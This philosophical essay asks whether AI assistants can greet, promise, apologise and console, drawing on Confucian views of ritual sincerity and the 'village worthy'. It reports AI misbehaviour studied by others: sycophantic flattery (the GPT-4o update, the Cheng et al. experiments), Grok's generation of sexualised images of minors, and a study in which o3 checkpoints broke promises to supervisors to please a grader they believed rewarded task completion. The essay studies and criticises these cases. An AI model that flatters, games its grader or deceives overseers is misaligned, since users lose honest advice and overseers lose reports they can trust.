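A greeting requires very little of the speaker. Suppose Mrs Okafor opens her pharmacy's app and reads "Good morning, Mrs Okafor." Greeting is an accepted procedure, and the app carries it out correctly if it is morning where she is. She completes it by replying or just asking her question. Standing is hardly a problem, because a shop can welcome customers with a sign on the door. If a greeting calls for goodwill, the app may fail Austin's fifth condition, but the greeting would then be insincere, not void. She is more likely to notice a failure of the sixth, for example if the app says "I'm here to help" and then refuses several times to connect her to a pharmacist.

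*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a similar case involving assertion. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Someone who denies that computers have intentions could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", but the difference might not matter to the passengers.

Thanks also require somebody to have received something. When an assistant writes "Thank you for your donation" on behalf of a food bank, the food bank has received the money and is thanking the donor through the assistant. The pharmacy can likewise thank Mrs Okafor for waiting, since her patience saved it from employing more staff. But if she mentions that her husband has died and the assistant replies "Thank you for trusting me with that", the wording is correct, but it is hard to say who has received anything.

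### Promises

John Searle classified promises as commissives, which commit the speaker to a future action, and thanks and apologies as expressives, which express the speaker's feelings. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) summarises his classification.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a user in Amsterdam whose assistant gives the starting time of a film in Hong Kong. When the user complains, the assistant promises to be more careful about the time in future. Unless the system stores a note of the complaint, it will be no more careful next week. If it can store one, the assistant could instead write, "I have saved Amsterdam as your location and will use it for film times." The assistant needs a working memory to keep that promise, and the user can check whether it has done so.

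Whether such a promise binds anyone depends on why promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the theories into four main types, which appeal to a special power to create obligations, a social convention, the expectations a promise raises, or a joint commitment. On the expectation view, the user in Amsterdam has a complaint if she relied on the assistant, regardless of what went on inside it. But there must be someone to whom she can address that complaint. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman argues that a promise binds because it expresses a resolve, or at least purports to. That account covers Hippolytus, but it would cover a chatbot only if a chatbot can owe it to someone to be resolute.

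### Apologies and repair

A serious apology expresses regret and also makes a commitment. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, compare chatbots' apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the most serious kind. Words alone can supply some of its twelve features: acknowledging the facts and the harm, and identifying the moral principle that makes the harm wrong. Others depend on the speaker, because only someone responsible for the wrong has the standing to accept blame, and that person must also commit to reform and redress. The remaining features are the right intentions and emotions, such as sorrow and guilt. The least serious kind is the rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about a delay.

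In one example from 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to help "make things right". Nobody offered to repay him, but Copilot asked for the topic so that it could give the correct information this time.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced a much fuller apology at the turn of 2026, after it had generated a sexualised image of two young girls. The note gave the date and the girls' estimated ages, said the image violated ethical standards and possibly the law, expressed deep regret, and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Several news organisations reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had told it to "write a heartfelt apology note", and that it wrote a defiant non-apology just as readily when asked.

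The note contains most of what wording can contribute to an apology, but it addressed the "Community" rather than the girls and did not commit anyone to do anything. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that xAI had not posted the note and had said nothing for days. When Fortune (2026) asked for comment, xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". The safety account of X, the platform where Grok runs, did say that X removes illegal content and suspends accounts. Days after the note, Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or undressed, at least 90 of them in under five minutes, according to a Wired review that Techdirt cites.

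A press officer can draft an apology and a defiant statement on the same morning, and neither counts until the company issues it. Techdirt concludes that a language model cannot apologise because it will write whatever a user requests, but the same flexibility doesn't stop a press officer's draft from becoming an apology. Grok's note resembles an unissued draft, or the lines of Austin's actor. xAI could have made it an apology by adopting it and acting on it. The company had apologised in 2025, after Grok praised Hitler.

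Magnus and colleagues argue that users who treat such notes as apologies for practical purposes learn only about an imaginary chatbot that is sorry. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a similar pretence is useful for assertions. A person can help a friend find a star by telling them to look above Orion's belt, without believing in Orion. Treating a chatbot's statements as testimony can likewise help a user learn about the world. Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had been right, since its apologies would carry information about its errors. Chatbots that apologise whenever a user sounds annoyed give no such information.

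*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, people found robots more likeable when they apologised, and more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. However, these studies measured impressions, and a robot might make an equally good impression with a plan that is never carried out.

### The company as the speaker

Several philosophers whom Löhr quotes attribute a chatbot's speech acts to the people behind it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that chatbots perform speech acts by proxy for the engineers who designed them. Philip Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and says ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

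Löhr agrees that this works for simple purchases. A customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks has a complaint against Amazon. But he thinks it fails for an assistant that keeps learning after the sale. Suppose a future Alexa fails to turn the oven on at six as instructed, or breaks a promise to buy a new product when it comes out. Amazon's technicians find no defect and say it is still learning. Löhr concludes that Amazon is not responsible and that the user has nobody else to blame, so people must either widen their notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that they have no words for what chatbots do.

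This lets companies avoid responsibility too easily. An employer cannot foresee everything a shop assistant says either, but may still have to honour what the assistant tells a customer. In a 2024 case in British Columbia, Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded him damages. It found that Air Canada had carelessly misled him, not that it had broken a promise, but he could still hold the airline to account.

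Löhr is right that speech creates obligations to particular people, and that a general liability for defective products does not fully replace them. A company can take on these obligations if it lets the assistant speak for it openly and within limits. Suppose a gas company charged a customer £40 too much. "I sincerely apologise for any frustration" commits nobody to returning the money. "We misread your meter and charged you £40 too much. Northgate Gas apologises and will refund the money by Friday" commits the company to a refund, provided that it has authorised its assistant to issue refunds and the payment system carries them out. The second message names the company because the company has the standing to apologise and the £40 to return. For a slip within the conversation, such as adding up a column wrongly, the assistant need only say "I made a mistake" and correct the total.

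In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives an emailed promise or job offer has been promised or offered anything, now that a model may have written it. If a manager reads the offer and sends it, the manager has made it, as managers did when secretaries wrote their letters. If software sends it without anyone's approval, the answer depends on whether the firm authorized the software to make offers.

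### Robots as bearers of rites

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler proposed in 2023 that robots could take part in ritual. They would treat robots as bearers of rites, with obligations that come from their roles, rather than as bearers of rights. They define a rite as a series of related acts, usually by more than one agent, that has symbolic meaning. The participants use it to recognise the value of what they do together and to take a stance towards each other, as two people do when they shake hands.

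Kim and Strudler concede that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities for this. Future robots could have them if functionalists are right that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in inference and behaviour. In case functionalists are wrong, Kim and Strudler fall back on the example of mountains in Japan, which people honour even though they are not conscious. But that example shows only that a thing can receive ritual respect, not that it can give it.

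They also borrow a comparison with a basketball team from the philosopher Craig Ihara. If the point guard fails to pass to an unmarked centre, any teammate may complain, and the centre has no special claim to the ball. The comparison suits a botched ceremony, which is spoiled for everyone present, but it fits apologies poorly, because an apology has to reach the person who suffered the wrong, and her neighbour cannot accept it for her. Kim and Strudler limit the model to groups such as families and teams, and would return to individual rights elsewhere. Moffatt did not belong to such a group with Air Canada. He was a passenger, and the airline owed the money to him.

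## Whether ritual without feeling is empty

Air Canada could pay Jake Moffatt what it owed him without feeling anything about his grandmother's death. If its chatbot had also written "I'm so sorry for your loss", the money would not have settled whether those words were worth anything. Many people would say they were worthless, for this reason:

1. A ritual or courtesy has worth only if it expresses reverence, care or grief that the performer has.
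2. A machine has no reverence, care or grief.
3. Therefore a machine's courtesies are empty.

Several passages in the Analects seem to require sincerity in ritual. But a performer who lacks one kind of sincerity may have another.

### Four kinds of sincerity

Suppose Helen goes to a colleague's funeral. She might be sincere in any of these ways:

- **Felt emotion.** She is sad that he has died.
- **Reverent attention.** She puts her phone away and listens to his widow.
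- **Settled commitment.** She will ring the widow in six months, whether or not she feels like it that day.
- **No contrary motive.** She has not come to impress the director who will choose his successor.

An undertaker at a funeral is probably not sad, since she has buried hundreds of strangers. But she pays close attention, and she would do the job properly even if nobody were watching. The family would not call her conduct empty, though they might be hurt if the dead man's brother behaved the same way. The feeling a ritual requires therefore seems to depend on the performer's role, as much else in li does.

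### What Confucius asks for

In Analects 3.3, Confucius asks what a man who is not ren can do with li. Ren (humaneness) belongs to a person's whole character, and someone can have it even when he feels nothing in particular, so settled commitment fits this passage better than momentary feeling. In Eno's translation, a man without ren can do nothing with li. In Charles Muller's, Confucius asks what such a man's propriety can be like, which suggests that the performance itself is defective. Confucius does not say in either version that nobody else could benefit from the man's performance.

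The clearest demand for felt emotion in book 3 of the Analects is 3.4, where Lin Fang asks about the root of li. Confucius answers that at a funeral it is better to be guided by grief than just to attend to the rules. But he is comparing two imperfect funerals, so his preference for grief does not imply that ritual without it is worthless.

Analects 3.12 requires people to be attentive in ritual. They should sacrifice to the spirits as though the spirits were present. Eno notes that some commentators stress "as though" and infer doubt about whether the spirits come at all. If they are right, a person can sacrifice properly without believing that anyone is there. Confucius adds that if he does not take part in a sacrifice, it is as though there had been none, so he could not send someone else to be reverent for him.

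In Analects 3.26, Confucius says he has nothing to learn from someone who performs li without reverence (jing) or attends a funeral without grief. He requires reverence in all ritual, and grief as well at funerals. His disciple Zizhang makes the same distinction in 19.1, where he calls for respect at a sacrifice and grief in mourning. Neither passage supports demanding strong emotion in a greeting or a thank-you letter.

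In Analects 17.11, Confucius asks whether jade and silk are all that people mean by li, and whether bells and drums are all they mean by music. The answer is obviously no, but he does not say what is missing. It could be any of the four kinds of sincerity, so the passage is evidence that display alone is not enough, but not that feeling in particular is required.

In Analects 5:24 (Muller's numbering), Confucius is ashamed of people who hide their resentment and act friendly. Such people have a feeling, but it contradicts how they act. The village worthy, who looks good without being good, is a related case.

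### Three years of mourning

The strongest support for the emptiness argument comes from Analects 17.21, where Zaiwo proposes shortening the mourning for parents from three years to one. He says that li and music would decay if an exemplary person (junzi) neglected them for three years, and that one year is a natural period because new grain replaces the old in that time. Confucius does not respond to the point about grain, but asks whether Zaiwo would be comfortable eating rice and wearing brocade so soon. When Zaiwo says he would, Confucius tells him to go ahead.

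Confucius then explains that an exemplary person in mourning does without good food and music because his grief keeps him from enjoying them. If Zaiwo no longer grieves, two more years of plain food would not express anything, which may be why Confucius does not order him to continue.

That reading takes the permission at face value, although Confucius may be speaking in anger. Jordan reads the passage to mean that li is a matter of history rather than convenience, so people should follow the rules even when they are a burden. After Zaiwo leaves, Confucius gives another reason. He says that Zaiwo is not ren, and that a child spends three years in its parents' arms, so Zaiwo had three years of their love. A person can owe something in return for love whatever he feels at the time, so commitment matters as well as grief.

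Eno does not find these reasons very convincing, and notes that Confucius calls the custom universal although it was distinctive of Zhou culture. He also notes that Zaiwo, who died in a failed coup, is the only disciple whom the Analects always shows in a bad light. Still, the passage is about a son, and Confucius does not ask whether the neighbours who came to the funeral would have been comfortable wearing brocade.

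### What a machine could have

Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a language model feels anything. Its own reports are weak evidence, because it learned from human writing how people talk about their feelings. The premise that a machine has no reverence, care or grief therefore goes beyond the evidence. A more cautious critic could say that nobody is entitled to assume a machine grieves, which is enough to make its condolences questionable.

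The other kinds of sincerity can be partly tested. A model that remembers a user's bereavement does much of what attention involves, though this may not be reverence if reverence requires awareness. Testers can also check whether a model stays considerate with rude users and in long conversations, as a settled commitment would require. A model doesn't attend a funeral in the hope of a promotion, as a person might, but a company may have trained it to keep lonely users talking. Freedom from bad motives is also only a modest achievement, since simple devices such as doorbells have it too.

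### Going through the form in order to feel

Most children say "thank you" before they feel grateful, and few people think the lesson is worthless. A defender of the emptiness argument can reply that the children are practising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Xunzi's view of ritual through a child who learns the piano because her parents buy her ice cream after each lesson. After years of practice she may come to love playing and need no reward.

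On this version of the argument, a ritual performed without feeling can have worth because it will lead to feeling. But writing condolence letters does not usually change a model, so anyone who defends a model's letters needs another reason to value them, since the model may never come to feel anything by writing them.

### Xunzi on mourning and rain

Xunzi compares bereavement to a wound, which takes longer to heal the bigger it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the three years of mourning give people suitable ways to express emotions that could otherwise disable them. The ritual also limits grieving. In *Filial Piety in Mourning for Parents*, a chapter of the Classic of Filial Piety on the Chinese Text Project, mourners may eat after three days, because the dead should not injure the living, and mourning stops after three years to show that it must have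 an end.

In Hubert Seiwert's 2025 selection from the Xunzi, a devoted son is enjoying himself with friends when a memory of the dead suddenly overcomes him. Xunzi thinks the ancient kings established sacrifice to give such feelings an outlet. The chief sacrificer offers food as though someone were going to taste it. After bowing the guests out, he changes his clothes and weeps as though someone else had left with them.

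Xunzi describes funeral objects that are deliberately useless, such as empty wine jugs, untuned zithers, and a carriage that the mourners bury after sending the horses home. The objects suggest that the dead person has only moved house, but nobody could use them, and Xunzi thinks this contrast emphasises the grief.

For Xunzi, mourning rites do more than express a grief that is already complete. They also give it a shape, an outlet and an end. But he also says their purpose is to send off the dead with grief and reverence, which he attributes to the people performing the rites. If a machine does not grieve, its mourning would have no grief to shape. It could still help people who do grieve, for instance by suggesting how a family with no religion might mark the first anniversary of a death.

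Xunzi's account of praying for rain is more useful to a defender of machine courtesy. He says that rain that follows prayer is no different from rain that comes without it. Educated people pray during a drought to mark the occasion in a cultured way, while the common people think the ceremony is supernatural. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that officials should still pray because of the effect on people. An official who leads the prayer need not believe it will work, or come to believe so through practice, and frightened farmers may still be glad that someone has publicly recognised their trouble.

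Yet Xunzi calls it unfortunate to take such ceremonies as supernatural. He thinks good preparation protects a state from famine during a drought, and a village that trusted in prayer might neglect its wells. Similarly, a chatbot's "I hope you feel better soon" is harmless as a polite form, but a user who takes it as proof of a friend's concern may not call a friend.

### Acting "as if"

In Mencius's case of the younger brother, a living person represented an ancestor at a sacrifice. In *Ritual Disjunctions*, Puett (2014) describes a version from the Book of Rites in which a new ruler sacrifices to his dead father, with the ruler's own son playing the dead man's part. The ruler has to serve his child as if the child were his father, though he knows who the child is.

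*Ritual and Its Consequences* (Seligman, Weller, Puett et al., 2008) argues that ritual creates a shared world that is always "subjunctive", like the grammatical mood of "if I were you", because people act as if a certain world were real. For example, two brothers who have quarrelled over a will may pass each other the potatoes politely at their mother's birthday dinner, as if they were friends. If they had to show only what they felt, the dinner could not go ahead. The book also claims that people who do without ritual have to keep producing new signs of sincerity (quoted in *Sincerity or Ritual*, First Things).

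Wong describes the "as if" space as a place for training, where people re-enact important events in detail and learn to manage the emotions involved. If that were its only purpose, a performer that never came to feel anything would gain nothing from it. But Puett, in *Ritual and Ritual Obligations*, questions the assumption that rituals essentially socialise people into a way of thinking and acting. The dinner is worth having even if the brothers never like each other.

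A machine could help keep up a world of this kind, for example by answering an insult politely so that an angry user calms down. The comparison fails when someone does not realise that the form may have no feeling behind it. Each brother knows the real situation, as the ruler knows his son, but a lonely user who believes that a chatbot misses him when he logs off is relying on something nobody has shown to be true.

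### Benevolence without compassion

Most scholars of Mencius think that a person with ren, or benevolence, must be disposed to feel compassion. Brys, in *Action-Based Benevolence*, argues that this conflicts with two other things Mencius believes:

- A ruler who keeps up the right policies for long enough will come to rule the known world. They include lower taxes, mulberry trees for silk and enough livestock for old people to eat meat (2A5, 7A22).
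- Nobody who lacks benevolence can come to rule the known world (7B13).

It follows that a ruler who keeps up the policies is benevolent. But a king could keep them up out of ambition, the motive Mencius appeals to in 1A7 when he advises King Xuan of Qi. Brys concludes that benevolence is a disposition to do benevolent things. Compassion makes people more likely to do them, but it is not required.

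In 2A6, however, Mencius says that the former kings had hearts that could not endure others' suffering, and so had governments of the same kind. Brys replies that a feature the former kings shared need not be essential to benevolence, any more than black hair would be if they had all had it. The comparison is weak, because Mencius treats the kings' hearts as the source of their governments, and hair color would play no such role. Ambition also seems a poor basis for a settled disposition. Once King Xuan ruled the world, he would have what he wanted and could raise taxes again.

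Brys is more convincing when he discusses neurodivergent people who do not have the expected feelings in some situations. He thinks it would be unjust to say that they cannot be benevolent no matter how much good they do. A man who feels little when he hears of a death but brings the widow dinner every Thursday for a year is surely a good neighbour.

If Brys is right, the objection about learners does not apply to benevolence, because feeling was never the goal of learning to be benevolent. A machine with stable, considerate conduct could then meet one condition people often think it must fail. But Brys leaves open whether the Analects differs from the Mencius here, and he quotes Curie Virág's view that Zaiwo lacks ren because he does not feel enough grief. His argument is also about benevolence, not ritual, so it does not show that a mourner can do without grief.

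### Care as expressive behaviour

According to Wong, Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley argued in 2017 that a robot does not need mental states to perform caring acts, because its gestures, movements and words can be enough for a caring relation. They pointed out that human carers under stress also have to express care they do not feel.

A nurse at the end of a double shift smiles at a frightened patient, and her smile does him good even if she feels only tired. She is still watching his breathing, will come back if he calls, and wants nothing from him. At that moment she lacks one kind of sincerity but has the other three. The example shows that care can survive a momentary lack of feeling, but Meacham and Studley need a stronger claim.

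Their argument does answer the objection about learners, because the patient benefits now, whatever the nurse or a robot may later feel. Wong accepts robotic care on two conditions: the robot's expressions must fit the community's existing manners of care, and the people receiving them must see them as care. The second condition should also require that people know what is caring for them, because otherwise a patient who mistook a recorded voice for a nurse's would meet it.

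### Worth to whom

A ritual can have worth for the person who performs it, for the person who receives it, and for the custom itself, which others will go on using. The emptiness argument does not distinguish between these. Zaiwo's plain food would have no worth to him as an expression of grief. The farmers benefit from the official's prayer whether or not he believes in it. The brothers' good manners help keep up the custom of family dinners. Fingarette, who thought a greeting gets its force from the shared act, would also resist judging its worth from the performer's feelings alone.

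Xunzi thinks the living owe the dead a proper funeral even though the dead can't feel anything. He says that being generous at births and stingy at deaths amounts to respecting people only while they can notice. A machine's condolence may reverse this situation, because the recipient feels a great deal and the machine may feel nothing. If so, the condolence's worth has to come from what it does for the recipient and the custom.

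### A condolence note

Suppose Peter has died, and Colin asks an AI assistant to write a note to Peter's widow, Joan. Colin tells it only that Peter was a colleague. The assistant writes: "Dear Joan, I was so sorry to hear about Peter. He was very patient with me when I was new. I have been thinking of you all week." Colin does not check whether any of this is true.

Suppose Colin first sends the note with a line added at the bottom: "I didn't know what to say, so an AI wrote this for me. Colin." Joan will not put much weight on what the note says about patience or a week of thinking. She will learn that Colin knows Peter has died and wanted her to have a note, which is a small kindness, like sending a card with a printed verse. This does not harm the practice of sending condolences, because Colin has not presented a machine's sentences as his own memories. But he has hardly taken part. By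 the standard of Analects 3.12, he has stayed away from the sacrifice, and he has also missed a chance to think about Peter.

Now suppose Colin leaves out the last line and passes the note off as his own. Joan may find it more comforting, because she thinks he remembers her husband's patience. But the note hides more than the nurse's smile, which hid only tiredness, because Colin was not thinking about Joan at all. A defender might still say that if she never finds out, she gains and nobody loses, just as the patient gains from the smile. Yet Joan may act on what she believes. If she has a bad night in March, she might ring Colin, believing he thought of her all week, instead of someone who really did. And if she learns the truth, she may start to doubt her other letters.

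A example with invented numbers shows how AI could damage the practice of writing condolence letters. Suppose half of Joan's acquaintances care about her loss. Without AI, 80 per cent of those who care write to her, and so do 10 per cent of those who don't. The probability that a letter's sender cares is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89 per cent. If AI lets people produce a note in ten seconds and nobody can tell who wrote it, perhaps 90 per cent of the first group write and 60 per cent of the second. The probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. People who spent an evening on their letters also lose, because Joan can no longer tell their letters from the rest. They may then need to show their sincerity in other ways, such as visiting her.

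Colin does not have to disclose every kind of help. If he had told the assistant about the afternoon Peter stayed late to show him the accounts, and it had only tidied his sentences, the memory and the attention would have been his. An assistant can also express sympathy to users itself, with a plain phrase such as "I'm sorry about your mother", which people understand as a courtesy. If it said "My heart is breaking for you", it would be claiming a feeling that nobody can confirm. If Colin remembers nothing about Peter, he would do better to write two lines himself, saying he is sorry and did not know Peter well.

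## The village worthy and the ingratiating assistant

An assistant that says its heart is breaking over a user's loss claims too much feeling. It can also go wrong by always telling users what they hope to hear. The early Confucians called a person who does this a village worthy (xiangyuan), and in Analects 17.13 Confucius calls him the thief of virtue. This seems harsh, since he robs nobody and his neighbours think well of him.

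### Nothing to blame

Mencius explains the charge in 7B37 (*Jin Xin II*, Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project). Wan Zhang asks why Confucius condemned people whom a whole village calls good. Mencius answers that their critics can find nothing to point to. They follow current customs, seem honest and unselfish, and please everyone. They also think they are right, so nobody can lead them to anything better.

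Mencius then quotes Confucius, who hated things that look like something better. Darnel, a weed, looks like grain, purple passes for vermilion, and the village worthy passes for a virtuous man. A farmer may water darnel until the harvest because he mistakes it for grain. Similarly, a village that takes its idea of goodness from the village worthy may not recognise a better person who disagrees with people.

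In Analects 13.24, Zigong asks about a man whom everyone in his village likes. Confucius replies that this is not enough to approve of him, nor would universal dislike be enough to condemn him. It is better, he says, if the good villagers like him and the bad ones dislike him. Analects 1.3 adds that clever words and an ingratiating expression seldom go with ren (humaneness). "Seldom" allows that some people are both charming and good, so Confucius is warning that charm and popularity are weak evidence of virtue. His advice in 13.24 is hard to apply, though, because it requires already knowing who the good villagers are.

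### How the village worthy differs from a hypocrite

Unlike an ordinary hypocrite, the village worthy may have nothing to hide. Mencius describes the ordinary kind in 7B11, a man who loves fame and may turn down a state of a thousand chariots, but whose face reveals his true character over a bowl of soup.

Scholars disagree about what is wrong with the village worthy. In *What's Wrong With Those Pesky "Village Worthies"?*, on Warp, Weft, and Way, Stephen Angle suggests that the Analects accuses village worthies of hypocrisy, while Mencius objects that they do only their minimal duties. Chris Fraser replies that they are unreflective conformists who go along with their group without being committed to any view of right and wrong. Johnny Kong thinks they want approval and have no standard of their own. Sung (2016), in *Xiang Yuan*, calls the village worthy an "appearance-only" hypocrite who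 escapes some common charges of hypocrisy but weakens morality from within and harms people who really are virtuous.

Mencius says that village worthies think they are right, which counts against reading them as deliberate frauds. But he also says they flatter their generation, and flattery suggests a wish to please, so Kong's reading seems to fit slightly better than Fraser's. Fraser also suspects that the attack is unfair to ordinary villagers, and he has a point, because any village needs people who fit in. Fitting in becomes a fault when it replaces judgement, as when a man tells each of two quarrelling brothers that the other is to blame.

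### Whether AI mechanises the village worthy

In *The Thief of Virtue*, published on the Blog of the APA in December 2025, the intellectual historian Thai Vo-Nhu argued that generative AI mechanises the village worthy. The village worthy has no secret self and adjusts his words to please his audience, unlike Molière's Tartuffe, who hides wicked desires behind a show of goodness. Vo-Nhu says a language model likewise produces the forms of virtue with nothing behind them, and can do so on an enormous scale. People who accept the results as good enough then come to expect less of each other.

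In his example, a writer used Passare, a platform for funeral directors, to draft an obituary for a parent. The AI wrote that the dead woman had found joy in "the gentle keys of her piano", but she had never played or owned one.

The piano is an odd illustration because any relative could point out what was wrong with it. A closer match for the village worthy would be an obituary in which every sentence is true but which would suit almost anybody's mother. Vo-Nhu's worry about falling standards fits that case well, since a family that had read a hundred such obituaries might not think to ask for more.

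Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to describing models in terms like these. Sycophancy is the usual word for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Germani and Spitale trace the word to a Greek term for an informer, someone who "showed the figs", and find that all its later senses also describe a person acting for a purpose. A model has no social aims and no advantage to gain, so they prefer "complacent". A complacent model lets a user's claims stand because its training rewarded agreement. If a company encourages this complacency to keep people using its product, the sycophancy is the company's.

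They are right that the blame belongs with the developers, who chose the model's rewards. Confucius could be indignant with a village worthy, but being indignant with a model is pointless. Their objection is weaker against the comparison itself. Darnel and purple dye have no social aims either, and Confucius hated them because people confuse them with grain and vermilion. Flattery from a model can likewise lower a user's standard for good advice, whether or not the model is trying to please.

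### The update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

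OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response, overruling the few people trained to notice what was wrong, much as one might judge the village worthy by asking the village. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision, and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

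### Flattery and apologies

It is fairly easy to measure whether a model agrees with a false statement, but many people ask models about quarrels, where there is no reference answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

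The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. On average the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be wrong.

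The Decoder describes one of these posts, from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". Models varied a great deal on the Reddit posts. Gemini 1.5 sided with the writer 18 per cent of the time and a small Qwen model 79 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI models from China, US flatter users too much, study finds* (2025).

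Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. In each experiment, some participants got replies that affirmed their actions and the others got replies that disapproved. The table compares the two groups' average ratings.

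| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirming ones. Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies higher in quality, and were more willing to use the model again after receiving them.

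The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as agreement. Mencius didn't treat silence as neutral either. In 7B31 he compares a scholar who keeps quiet to gain some end, when he ought to speak, to a man who breaks through his neighbour's wall.

Whether a reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how participants judged the dispute. Making an assistant colder will therefore not solve the problem, and an assistant can be warm without causing it. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so its percentages for them may well be out of date. But the effect on people depends on a reply's content, so it should apply to any model that still flatters them.

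### Agreement and praise inside a model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether false agreement and flattery come from the same process. In a typical prompt, a user says he believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without a suggested answer, so ignorance alone could not explain a wrong reply.

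Researchers compared false agreement, true agreement and praise. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activations over examples that contained it and subtracted the average over examples that did not. The result, *w*, is a direction in activation space. They could then add a multiple of *w* while the model was running, changing an activation *h* to *h* + α*w*, and observe the effect.

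In a Qwen model, the directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise stayed largely separate from both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model accept more wrong claims, with little effect on true agreement or praise. Adding it had similar effects in two smaller models.

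A developer who trains a model to stop saying "What a brilliant question!" may therefore not reduce its false agreement. The result also counts against Vo-Nhu's claim that the machine is incapable of truth. When these models accepted 5 as the answer, their activations differed from those when they agreed honestly. But most of the evidence comes from tests on simple facts, and a quarrel between sisters has no equally clear right answer.

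People who read chatbot conversations also seem to separate the elements of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants rate chatbots across three studies. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants tended to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, but their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. User ratings may therefore discourage obsequiousness more effectively than they discourage false agreement. The scale works without an answer key, but a chatbot would also score highly for agreeing enthusiastically with someone who was right.

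### Pleasing the grader

During training, a grader, usually an automated process, scores a model's replies. The model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so a critic could not point to any behavior that sets the second apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could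 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

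None of these versions was a finished product, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may behave this way in some settings and not in others. They also mention signs of similar reasoning in newer models, such as early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would check.

The late version of o3 did more than let a claim stand. It acted on a belief about its grader, and that belief sometimes appeared in its written reasoning, so "complacent" describes it poorly. It resembles the lover of fame in 7B11 more than the village worthy, because something in the model could expose it. This fault also differs from flattering users, since a model that believed its grader rewarded rudeness might well be rude.

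### A formula for polite speech

People can care about how they come across without being ingratiating. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that helps distinguish the two. Erica Yoon and colleagues developed the model in 2020 to explain, for example, how people talk about a friend's disappointing cake.

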